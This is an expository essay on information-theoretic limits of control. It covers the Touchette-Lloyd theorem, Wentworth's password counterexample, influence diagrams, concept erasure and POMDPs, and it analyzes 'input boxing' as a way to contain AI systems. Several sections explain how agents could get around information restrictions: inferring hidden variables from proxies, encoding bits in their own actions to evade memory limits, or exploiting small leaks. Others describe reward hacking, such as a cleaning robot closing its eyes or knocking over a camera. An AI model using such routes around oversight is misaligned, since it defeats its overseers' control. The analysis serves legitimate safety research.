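*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

A blind player can do no better than to enter some fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. Two of the 32 strings then lead to the output 00000, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can enter 11111 or 01111 to match it, so that three strings lead to 00000. Seeing more bits helps as follows:

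| Bits seen | Strings that lead to 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

In this game B is 1 bit. A blind player removes that much entropy when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, because entering 11111 then makes the output certain. By the theorem, a player who sees four bits can therefore remove at most 5 bits of entropy, but actually removes only 2.17. Seeing the fifth bit lets the player remove another 2.83. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total removed, not the amount each extra bit adds. For an overseer, this means that hiding one bit from a player who sees all five reduces the entropy the player can remove by more than hiding the other four afterwards.

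Information doesn't guarantee success either. A player who sees the whole string and always enters its exact opposite has 5 bits of mutual information with the string but removes no entropy.

The theorem can also help an observer who doesn't know what the player can see. If a player removes 2.17 bits, at least 1.17 of them must have come from observation, since a blind policy accounts for at most 1. This is a poor estimate of the true figure, which is 4. *Proof Explained* gives two ways to improve it. One is to change the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, this player guesses right every time and removes 4 bits, which proves that it is using at least 3. The other is to take account of what the outcome reveals about the action, because the proof ignored that information. Putting it back gives a tighter limit:

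ΔH ≤ B + I(X; A) − I(X′; A)

For the same player on the original test, this raises the estimate to 3.06 bits. But an observer has to know the player's actions to use it, and could then usually calculate the mutual information directly.

### Blunt actions and unstable systems

How much an agent needs to observe depends on which actions it has. Foam earplugs reduce noise without measuring it, but noise-cancelling headphones must measure the incoming sound to emit an inverted copy of it. An agent that could reset the single bit to 0 would not need to observe it. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the agent needs information only because its actions merely rearrange the states. An agent that loses its observations therefore has a reason to switch to actions that send many states to the same result. B is an upper limit on how much entropy those actions can remove.

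Some systems become less predictable by themselves, so B is negative. Touchette and Lloyd analyze the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each value x is followed by rx(1 − x). When r is 3.7825, the sequence never settles, although it would stay at about 0.7355 if it landed there exactly. In their simulation, a controller that measured the current value and adjusted r slightly held the sequence near that point from step 50 to step 150. When they switched the controller off, the chaos resumed immediately.

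On average, each step of such a system stretches a small interval of possible values by a factor of 2^λ, which adds λ bits of uncertainty. A controller must observe at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. For example, if small errors double at every step, the controller needs one bit per step.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a general result of this type for systems that a controller must hold in a steady state. The controller needs to gather information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise without control. They find that in many cases the best strategy is to reverse the uncontrolled motion in a probabilistic sense. They apply the result to problems including particle trapping and microbial navigation. For tasks like these, an overseer who keeps an agent's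 information below the required rate can be sure that the agent will not achieve the target, however capable it is.

Extending the original theorem to a sequence of actions is harder. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the result of adding up the mutual information between state and action at each step as "very weak". The sum limits the entropy reduction of only some strategies, because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd deal with this in continuous time by counting only the information each new observation adds to the controller's history. An agent with a memory can therefore do more at a given moment than its latest observation alone would allow.

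### Wentworth's conjecture

Reducing entropy is a narrow goal. Wentworth wanted a limit that applies to agents with any goal, and conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization.

He counts bits of optimization differently from both methods described earlier. In his setup, the agent receives a random goal, written as a long string of coin tosses, and acts on that goal and whatever it observes. The number of bits of optimization is the most an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent that always produces the same outcome scores zero, because an onlooker can't learn anything about its goal that way. By this measure, optimization is the ability to bring about whichever outcome the goal requires.

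The conjecture holds in the simplest case. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from the bit and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the bit performs zero bits of optimization, because both outcomes are equally likely whatever it does. If the agent sees the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization.

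Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs all zeros. An agent that can't see the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so the output carries about a billionth of a bit about the agent's goal. An agent that sees the password can send any message it likes, so 50 bits of observation give it a million bits of optimization. A longer message would make the gain arbitrarily large.

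### How the password and the theorem fit together

The counterexample is consistent with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, although the two seem to conflict even after allowing for their different measures. A smaller lock shows why they are consistent. The state is a random string of 16 bits, of which the first 4 are a password and the other 12 are a payload. The agent guesses the password. If the guess is right, all 16 bits become zeros; otherwise, nothing changes.

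A blind agent guesses right one time in sixteen. If it always enters 0000, the final entropy is:

1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 16 = 15.25 bits

An agent that can't see the password removes 0.75 bits of entropy. An agent that sees it always guesses right, so the final state is certain and all 16 bits are removed. Observing four bits therefore increases the entropy reduction by 15.25 bits.

Wentworth's measure gives a similar result for a version where the correct password lets the agent write any 12-bit message. Seeing the password raises the agent's score from about 0.75 bits to 12.

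The theorem still holds because B is about 12, not 0.75. A blind policy can start from any distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be 0000 and only the payload is random. An agent that always enters 0000 then removes all 12 bits of the payload's entropy. The theorem's limit for an agent that sees the password is therefore 12 + 4 = 16, which the sighted agent achieves.

But in that favourable distribution, the blind agent doesn't need to see the password, because the baseline already includes the four bits of knowledge that the restriction is supposed to withhold. So the theorem's bound on what an agent with a given amount of information can do is correct, but it can greatly understate how much a particular agent loses when it can't see the password.

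A single bit of observation is enough to produce such a gap. *Proof Explained* describes a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. Suppose the string is equally likely to be either of two strings, so its entropy is one bit. A player who can tell which it is always guesses right and reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to 3.48 bits. One bit of observation therefore improves the result by 3.48 bits.

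### A limit that uses the agent's real position

One reply to Wentworth's question contained the beginnings of a more useful limit. An agent that can't see a signal can guess what it would have been and act accordingly. If there are k possible signals, then:

P(success with the signal) ≤ k × P(success of the best blind policy)

The left-hand side is the sum, over the k signals, of the probability that the signal arrives and the agent then succeeds. The largest term is at least 1/k of the total. A blind agent that always acts as though it had received the signal for that term succeeds with at least that term's probability.

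A reading of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can multiply the probability of success by at most 2ⁿ. On a logarithmic scale, n bits of observation therefore add at most n bits of optimization. Both locks reach this limit. Reading 4 bits raises the probability of success from 1/16 to 1 with the small lock, and reading 50 bits raises it from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1 with Wentworth's. The payload and the message don't affect this calculation, because it measures how likely the agent is to achieve its aim, not how much changes when it does. The same argument applies to expected utility if the worst outcome has a utility of zero.

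This limit depends on the number of different signals the agent might receive, and mutual information can't be substituted for that number. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit password, and there is a 1% chance that the agent sees it. The average leak is only 0.2 bits, but the agent's chance of opening the lock rises from about one in a million to one in a hundred. An overseer who limits the average leak can still leave an agent with a substantial chance of success.

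### Why the baseline doesn't carry over to utility

*Proof Explained* expresses the hope of restating the Touchette-Lloyd theorem in terms of expected utility. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg had already extended the theorem to convex cost functions, which cover a broader class of aims than reducing entropy. For expected utility, however, a baseline that allows any starting distribution makes the result trivial.

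This is because expected utility is an average over combinations of state and action, so it can't exceed the utility of the best combination. A blind agent reaches that maximum if the best state is certain and it always takes the best action. In the investor's example, if the venture is certain to be good, a blind investor backs it and gets 10, and no forecast could lead to more. So no sighted agent can beat the baseline, and we can't infer from its performance how much it has observed.

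### Reaching a goal instead of reducing entropy

A theorem from August 2026 keeps mutual information but replaces entropy with distance from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy's loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the goal to the outcomes that the policy produces. The average is over the states the agent might face, as it really faces them. The main inequality is:

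L₀ ≤ L + I + K√L

L is the policy's loss, and L₀ is the smallest loss any policy could achieve with restricted information. I is the mutual information between the agent's action and the full information, beyond what the restricted information provides. K√L is a correction term, where K is a constant for the problem. If the policy achieves the goal perfectly, L is zero, so the correction disappears and I must be at least L₀.

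For the small lock, suppose the goal is all zeros whatever the starting state. The best blind policy under this measure is to guess at random, which succeeds one time in sixteen for each password, so L₀ is 4 bits. A policy that always opens the lock has zero loss, and the theorem correctly implies that it must use at least 4 bits of information. In the leaky 20-bit lock, the leak provides only 0.2 bits of information but reduces the loss from 20 bits to about 6.6. Without the correction term, the theorem would wrongly imply that this is impossible.

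The following example shows what the change of measure achieves. It rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it is dry, and its goal is to succeed every time. An agent that cannot observe the weather can do no better than go out and choose at random whether to take an umbrella, for a loss of 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather has a loss of 0.014 bits. The new theorem implies that this agent must have some information about the weather, and the actual minimum is 0.92 bits.

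The original theorem implies nothing about this agent. A blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, like the cook who burns every burger, but it makes the outcome completely predictable. It therefore removes the full bit of entropy, slightly more than the successful agent removes.

Entropy is even less suitable for goals that require unpredictability. A good poker player has to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing with the same hand. The August 2026 theorem allows such goals. Its baseline, L₀, is also easier to calculate than B. Finding B means searching over every possible starting distribution, while a simple iterative procedure converges on L₀ as long as the agent has some chance of producing each outcome that the goal requires.

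These advantages require a correction term, which is small for agents that nearly always succeed and can be large for those that seldom do. The theorem is therefore useful for showing that a reliable agent must be observing something, but much less useful for ruling out an occasional success by an agent with little information.

### Input boxing

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, has proposed using such limits to contain an AI system. Its proposal, "input boxing", restricts the information a system has about the world, whereas "output boxing" restricts what the system can do. On this account, a system starts with some information from its training, gains more through its sensors, and uses it up by acting. It can't perform a task that requires more bits than it has. The group assumes that the system draws every possible inference from its data, so the limit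 is supposed to apply to an agent of any intelligence.

Wentworth's password is an obvious problem for this proposal, because it shows that a few bits can have an enormous effect. Convergence Analysis replies that a password is useful only because it gives access to more information. If the overseer also restricts that information, the system should remain contained.

The small lock is a counterexample to this reply. The agent sees 4 bits, enters them and observes nothing else, not even the payload or whether the lock opened, yet it removes 16 bits of entropy. In the version with a message, the agent writes the message itself, so it has nothing more to learn there either. The password is powerful because someone has already built a lock that turns a correct entry into a large change.

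The idea of a budget that runs down is also doubtful, because some observations stay useful much longer than others. A password works until somebody changes it, whereas a measurement of a chaotic system goes out of date within a few steps.

Including the agent's prior knowledge of how the lock works in the budget, as Convergence Analysis might suggest, doesn't restore a limit of one bit for one bit, because rules can be much shorter than their effects. Suppose a toy world has 65,536 bits, so specifying a position takes 16 bits, and whenever two particular bits match, the world swaps two blocks of 1,000 bits each. Listing every swap separately takes four positions per swap, or 64,000 bits in total, far more than the 1,000 bits the agent can set. Describing the swaps in terms of blocks takes only four positions and a length, or about 74 bits.

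In one sense, the central claim of input boxing is true by definition. If a task can't be done reliably with fewer than a certain number of bits, an agent with fewer can't do it reliably. But that number is hard to find. The agent needs only 4 bits for the small lock, but an overseer who saw a 16-bit change in the lock might conclude that the agent needed 16 and that it would be safe to allow 8.

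We also can't tell which tasks are dangerous from the amount of knowledge in a good policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, in which every possible set of dynamics is equally likely beforehand. They prove that an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly n log m bits of information about the dynamics. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. The figure is the same for every goal, harmful or harmless, except one under which all outcomes are equally good.

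Even an agent with no information about the password opens the small lock one time in sixteen. An overseer can therefore at most make success unlikely, which the limit based on guessing the signal can guarantee. If the best blind policy has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of success, an agent that receives 20 bits has at most a 2⁻³⁰ chance, or about one in a billion. This holds for an agent of any intelligence and over any number of steps, provided the 20 bits include everything the agent observes.

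To rely on this guarantee, an overseer has to work out how well a blind agent could do with the same prior knowledge and opportunities. An agent that gets sixteen attempts at the small lock can try every password, so hiding the password achieves nothing if the lock stays open afterwards. The overseer must also count every channel that could carry information to the agent. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a crude camera whose picture might be affected by the vibration of nearby voices.

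For a system that reads text, the bit count soon becomes too large to be useful. A message of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, can carry up to 475 bits. The guarantee would then not rule out the system opening any lock with a shorter password with certainty, although hardly any messages of that length would contain the password. To do better, the overseer has to consider what the bits are about. Convergence Analysis suggests withholding only the information a system would need for dangerous actions, which would be more practical but would give up the guarantee.

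When engineers have a mathematical model of a system and its sensors, they can calculate more specific limits. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) derives a lower bound on the expected cost of any controller with only partial observations. The bound is tighter than one based on blind control because it accounts for how the information a sensor provides depends on how well the controller is doing. It can show that a task isn't feasible with a particular sensor, which an overseer would want to know before relying on a restriction. An AI system that reads and writes text in an open-ended environment is much harder to model this way.

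## Hidden variables and the signals that stand in for them

An overseer who wants to withhold only the information an agent would need for a dangerous action has to know which signals carry it. Hiding the direct reading of a variable is often not enough, because the agent may be able to infer the variable from other signals, which researchers often call proxies. The cook who lost the temperature display could still judge a patty by its colour, and a variable in a large dataset may have dozens of proxies. To hide the information, the overseer has to deal with every combination of signals from which the agent could infer it.

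### How weak signals add up

Suppose a hidden variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent scores 1 for naming its value correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent can see several signals that each match the variable 70% of the time, with independent errors. Its best policy is to go with the majority. With three signals, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

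The same calculation for other numbers of signals gives:

| Signals visible | Chance of being right | Loss from hiding the variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

An agent that saw the variable would always be right, so the last column is 1 minus the agent's chance of being right without seeing it. This is also the most the agent would give up to see the variable. Each signal carries only 0.12 bits, but eleven of them together restore most of the accuracy the agent lost when the variable was hidden, which removes most of its reason to uncover the variable.

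Hiding two of the eleven signals lowers the agent's accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.90. An overseer would have to hide nine to bring it down to 0.70. The agent then does no better with the two remaining signals than with one, because it has to guess whenever they disagree.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that every signal responds to the same intermediate variable, which matches the hidden one 80% of the time, and that each signal matches the intermediate variable five times in six. Each signal is still right 70% of the time, but adding more signals cannot raise the agent's accuracy above 80%.

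Two signals can together reveal a hidden variable even if neither is statistically related to it on its own. Suppose the hidden variable is a single bit. One visible signal is a random bit, the key, and the other is the hidden bit, flipped whenever the key is 1. Each signal matches the hidden bit half the time, but an agent that sees both can undo the flip and always recover the hidden bit.

### Drawing the problem as a graph

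An overseer who doesn't know the exact probabilities may still know which variables affect which. A causal influence diagram records this as a graph of decisions, utilities, and chance variables for everything else. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B, and an arrow into a decision means the agent sees that variable before choosing. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have since used them to predict what a trained system will do, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

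*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the goal of making the user fit. The right answer depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone.

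To find out which of these variables could be useful, we need to know when one variable can carry information about another. A rule called d-separation answers this by checking every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. What matters is how the arrows meet at each variable along the path:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes unless we already know B. Once we know the step count, the distance estimate can't add anything about physical activity.
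- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless we know B. Physical activity raises both the step count and fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness as long as the activity itself is hidden.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if we know B or something that B affects. A burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. They are unrelated in general, but if the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

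A path is open if information can pass through every variable along it. If the known variables block every path between A and C, they d-separate A from C, so A provides no further information about C.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use this rule to state a criterion for the value of information. It covers a single decision D and any variable X that D does not affect. First add an arrow from X to D, as though the agent could see X. The graph allows X to have positive value exactly when:

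X is not d-separated from the utilities that D affects, given D and the agent's other observations

For the calorie system, physical activity meets this condition because it directly affects fitness. The step count also meets it, through the fork in which physical activity affects both the step count and fitness. The distance estimate does not meet it, because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already observes.

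If an overseer hides the step count, that path opens, and a distance estimate that had no value under any set of probabilities can become valuable. Testing which signals an agent uses before a restriction therefore doesn't show which ones it could use afterward.

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe two possibilities when a variable has value but the agent can't see it. The agent may infer the variable from what it does see, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. If the graph is only an approximation of reality, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

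### Predicting grades without seeing race

In the 2021 paper's main example of a substitute signal, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. In this hypothetical case, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and the quality of their education determines their grade. Gender has no effect on grades.

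```
race ──► high school ──► education ──► grade ──► accuracy
              │                                     ▲
              └────► predicted grade ───────────────┘
                            ▲
gender ─────────────────────┘
```

Race has no value of information here because, apart from its effect through the prediction, it affects accuracy only through the student's high school, which the model already observes. The model's predictions can still depend on race, because with a different race, the same student might have attended a different school and so received a different predicted grade.

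Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting the variable to a different value would change the decision in at least some circumstances. To check whether a graph allows a response incentive, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the value-of-information criterion. The graph allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when a path along the remaining arrows leads from that variable to the decision.

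In the grade example, the arrow from gender disappears but the arrow from high school stays. The graph therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though the model receives gender as an input and not race. When the incentive is present, every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness, a standard test that requires that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the decision.

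The university can remove the incentive by hiding high school as well. But this opens the path from race to accuracy, so race can now have value. In an invented example, half of the students belong to group A and half to group B. North School takes 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and South School takes the rest. At North, 90% of students later earn high grades, compared with 30% at South. The model predicts a high or low grade for each student.

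| What the model sees | Best policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School, with or without race | Predict high for North | 0.80 |
| Race only | Predict high for group A | 0.68 |
| Neither | Predict high for everyone | 0.60 |

Hiding the school lowers accuracy by 0.20 and makes the predictions the same for both groups. It also raises the value of knowing a student's race from zero to 0.08. If the model then gets access to race, it predicts high grades for all of group A and none of group B, compared with 80% and 20% when it could see the school. Hiding a useful signal from a model that has a cruder substitute can therefore make it rely on the variable its designers wanted it to ignore.

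This can happen even when the model doesn't see race directly. If it sees a postcode that identifies the student's group 90% of the time, its accuracy is 0.64 and it responds to race again. Everitt and colleagues warn about unanticipated correlations like this one and suggest that checking which hidden variables have value could reveal the problem early.

### What a graph leaves open

The criterion is complete, so no other test based only on the graph could rule out more variables. Each variable that meets the criterion is valuable under at least one set of probabilities and utilities, but not necessarily under all of them.

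The proof constructs a case in which seeing X improves the agent's score. If X meets the criterion, an open path connects it to a utility that the decision affects. The proof places a fair coin toss on this path, copies the result to both X and the utility, and gives the agent a score of 1 if its decision matches the toss. The agent scores 1 every time if it sees X and averages one half if it doesn't. If the path contains colliders, each one combines the bits on either side of it, as the key did with the hidden bit, and the agent needs X to unscramble them.

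This construction is necessary because statistical dependence alone doesn't make a signal valuable. The investor's 57%-accurate forecast depends on the state of the venture, and its graph meets the criterion, but the investor does just as well without it. According to Everitt and colleagues, an earlier attempt to prove completeness failed because it overlooked the difference between dependence and value.

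A graph also can't show how much a variable is worth. It has the same arrows whether a signal is right 51% of the time or always. *Agent Incentives* notes that its results can't determine the relative strength of incentives or relationships between variables that change over time.

Calculating the value of information requires specifying more of the problem. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) calculates the largest factor by which information could multiply an agent's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are. For someone deciding whether to buy a used car that may be defective, this factor is 2. This matches the earlier limit based on guessing the signal, since there are two possible signals. It assumes the most favourable payoffs, so a particular buyer may gain much less or nothing.

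The graph must also include the agent's true goal. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Two hypothetical universities both base admission partly on an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other secretly wants fewer women and uses the choice of department to infer gender. Only the second has a reason to want to know an applicant's gender, but someone who sees the inputs and not the goal can't tell the two apart, because gender influences admission by the same causal path at both.

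### Several decisions and imperfect memory

Most agents make more than one decision, and a later decision can make up for information that an earlier one lacked. Suppose an agent acts twice and both actions could depend on X, but only the second has to match it. If X is hidden only from the first action, the agent can still do just as well.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the criterion to such cases. One deletes an arrow into a decision if it can't carry useful information, then checks the remaining arrows again, since each deletion can make another arrow useless. Any arrow from a chance variable that survives has positive value under some set of probabilities and utilities. Their proof has to construct problems in which later decisions can't compensate for earlier ones. They do this by making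 the later decision report a bit of a hidden string, and letting the earlier decision determine which bit it can see.

The result requires the graph to be soluble, meaning the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and actions always satisfies this. The criterion also doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. If an agent's first action should always be the same, the agent can assume this when choosing its second action, without needing a record of the first.

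Forgetting can make it much more valuable for an agent to see its own past action. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees a coin toss, takes an action, forgets the toss and must then name the result. If the agent can still see its action, it can use that action to record the result and always be right; otherwise it is right half the time. The graph isn't soluble, because the right way to interpret the action depends on how the agent chose to encode the result.

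No complete criterion is known for such graphs. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test that can show that some observations and past decisions are worthless even when the agent forgets. Carey and colleagues prove that one of the test's conditions is necessary. If that condition fails throughout a graph, and every decision and observation passes the basic checks for a single decision, then any observation could be valuable. They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary too.

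Agents can get around a restriction by creating substitute signals themselves. In another example from the 2024 paper, the agent encodes a bit in whether two of its actions match. When it later makes a decision without access to the bit, it recovers the bit by comparing the two actions. An overseer who limits an agent's memory would therefore have to consider everything the agent can write down or change, including actions it takes for other reasons.

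### Adversarial blinding

Designers could try to remove a variable from everything the agent's decisions depend on, rather than find and hide each substitute signal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call this adversarial blinding in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They suggest making it impossible for an agent to have mutual information with some part of its environment, or penalizing such information during training. They propose it mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. An agent that can't understand how its reward is generated should find it harder to cheat.

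In the usual method, one network turns the agent's inputs into an internal representation, and a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the forbidden variable from that representation. Training rewards the adversary for accurate predictions and penalizes the first network for them.

If the blinding were exact, the representation would be statistically independent of the variable, and so would any decision based only on that representation. No majority vote or unscrambling could then recover the variable. Exact blinding is therefore a much stronger restriction than hiding only the variable itself.

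Exact blinding can also lower accuracy much more. When the grade model sees only the student's school, a representation of the school that is independent of race has to treat both schools alike, because the proportions of the two groups differ between them. Accuracy then falls from 0.80 to 0.60, as it did when the school was hidden, although the school also contains information about education that is unrelated to race.

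If the blinding step has access to race as well as school, it can preserve more. The best policy then predicts high grades for everyone at North and for a random three quarters of group B's students at South. In each group, 80% of students get a high prediction, so the prediction has no mutual information with race, and its accuracy is 0.68. But the policy still responds to race, because a student at South always gets a low prediction if their record lists them in group A and usually gets a high one if it lists them in group B. Removing mutual information and removing a response incentive are therefore different goals, and a designer has to decide which one matters.

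It is hard to choose what to hide from an agent to prevent reward hacking. If a camera determines the cleaning robot's reward by looking for dirt, the dirt itself carries information about the reward, so a robot blind to everything correlated with its reward couldn't find the dirt. Designers would have to hide something narrower, such as where the camera is or how its software works. Blinding is also open to a concern that Amodei and colleagues raise about a different proposal, in which an agent would be indifferent to certain variables. Designers must make sure that they have picked the variables they care about, not imperfect stand-ins for them.

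Even a well-chosen target may not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. A robot that knows nothing about the camera might knock it over by accident, and the resulting higher reward could train it to do so again. A penalty that reduces mutual information without eliminating it gives even weaker assurance, because a small average leak can greatly improve an agent's chances, as it did with the 20-bit lock.

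### Erasing a concept from a learned representation

Most of the later evidence on whether such blinding works comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove attributes such as gender from the representations that language models produce. The simplest methods find the directions in the representation that correspond to the attribute and delete them. One of these, LEACE, provably prevents any linear classifier, which can only take a weighted sum of features, from recovering the attribute. But LEACE can leave in place a pair of features like the key and the scrambled bit, because neither is correlated with the attribute on its own, and a nonlinear classifier can combine them to recover it.

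Adversarial training aims to remove nonlinear traces of an attribute too, but it has often left some behind. Even if the adversary can't predict the attribute, another classifier might. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained new nonlinear classifiers on representations from which several earlier methods were supposed to have removed the attribute. On three standard tasks involving gender or race, the classifiers still predicted the attribute 12 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier method when the model had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points better when it hadn't. Their own method, Obliviator, reduces the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute in many small steps, and it brought the classifiers close to chance.

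Thorough erasure usually also removes useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that deleting a few dimensions can make an attribute much harder to recover, but strong erasure often means neutralizing a large part of the representation. But Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender did less damage to predictions of a person's profession when the representation came from a more capable model. The damage was mild with one 7-billion-parameter model when profession labels were available during erasure. They conclude that the damage may reflect how a particular model stores the two attributes rather than a necessary link between them.

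A better method can also reduce how much useful information erasure removes. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce a representation that is independent of the attribute, and another to reconstruct the original from that representation plus the attribute's true value. This encourages the first network to discard the attribute and keep everything else. They erased gender from representations of short biographies until a classifier could identify it only about 56% of the time, close to chance. A second classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy under Obliviator was 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. Much of the profession information lost under Obliviator was therefore lost because of the method, not because gender was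 erased.

Erasing an attribute can make some loss of other information unavoidable, however. Simai and colleagues prove that if the representation is fully independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, the representation keeps all the other information. Their proof assumes that this other information is independent of the attribute. They point out that when the two are entangled, perfect erasure and perfect preservation may not be possible together. Race and school are entangled in the grade example. Real training also may not reach the ideal result that the proof describes. In their test on a small LLaMA model, they compared methods at a point where a classifier could still identify gender about 63% of the time.

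These experiments show that erasure has improved considerably since 2016, but their task was easier than hiding information from an agent. The researchers knew which attribute to remove, had labelled examples of it, and worked with fixed representations of short texts from fairly small models. An agent keeps receiving new inputs and may be able to take actions that reveal the erased information.

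## Planning with hidden state, and why an action can be worth what it reveals

An agent that acts more than once can use an early action to find out what it cannot see, then act on the answer later. AI researchers and engineers use a model called the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to work out when such probing is worthwhile and how much of the performance lost to a restriction the agent can recover by probing.

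### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research to AI planning. Its parts are:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- a set of observations
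- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′
- a discount factor γ, usually just below 1

The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Restricting what the agent can observe changes only two parts of the model, the observations and their probabilities O.

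A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can do very badly when the state is hidden. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives an example with two states that look identical. One action moves the agent from the first state to the second, and the other moves it back. The reward is 1 for each successful move and −1 for each attempt that leaves the agent where it was. With γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would get a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that can't see the state and has no memory gets at most −8 by repeating one action, and an expected total of 0 by tossing a coin each time. But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate actions and get at least 8. Its first move may fail, but it then knows which state it is in, because each action always leads to the same state wherever the agent began.

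### Why the belief is all the agent needs to remember

A complete record of actions and observations would grow forever. The agent can replace it with a belief, which it updates after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to s′. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

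Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability. When it tries to move east it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, and a wall at either end keeps it in place. Its belief changes as follows if it moves east twice without seeing the goal:

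| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After one move | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| After two moves | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.74 |

The robot has seen only blank squares, but it can now be fairly confident that it is at the east end, because two moves east from anywhere else would probably have taken it onto the goal.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same chance of producing each future state, observation and reward after either one, so the agent has no reason to treat them differently. This assumes that the agent knows T and O. If it doesn't, the unknown probabilities become part of the hidden state, like the scale of the cook's unmarked thermometer.

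### The value of a belief

The best expected total reward from a belief, V(b), satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

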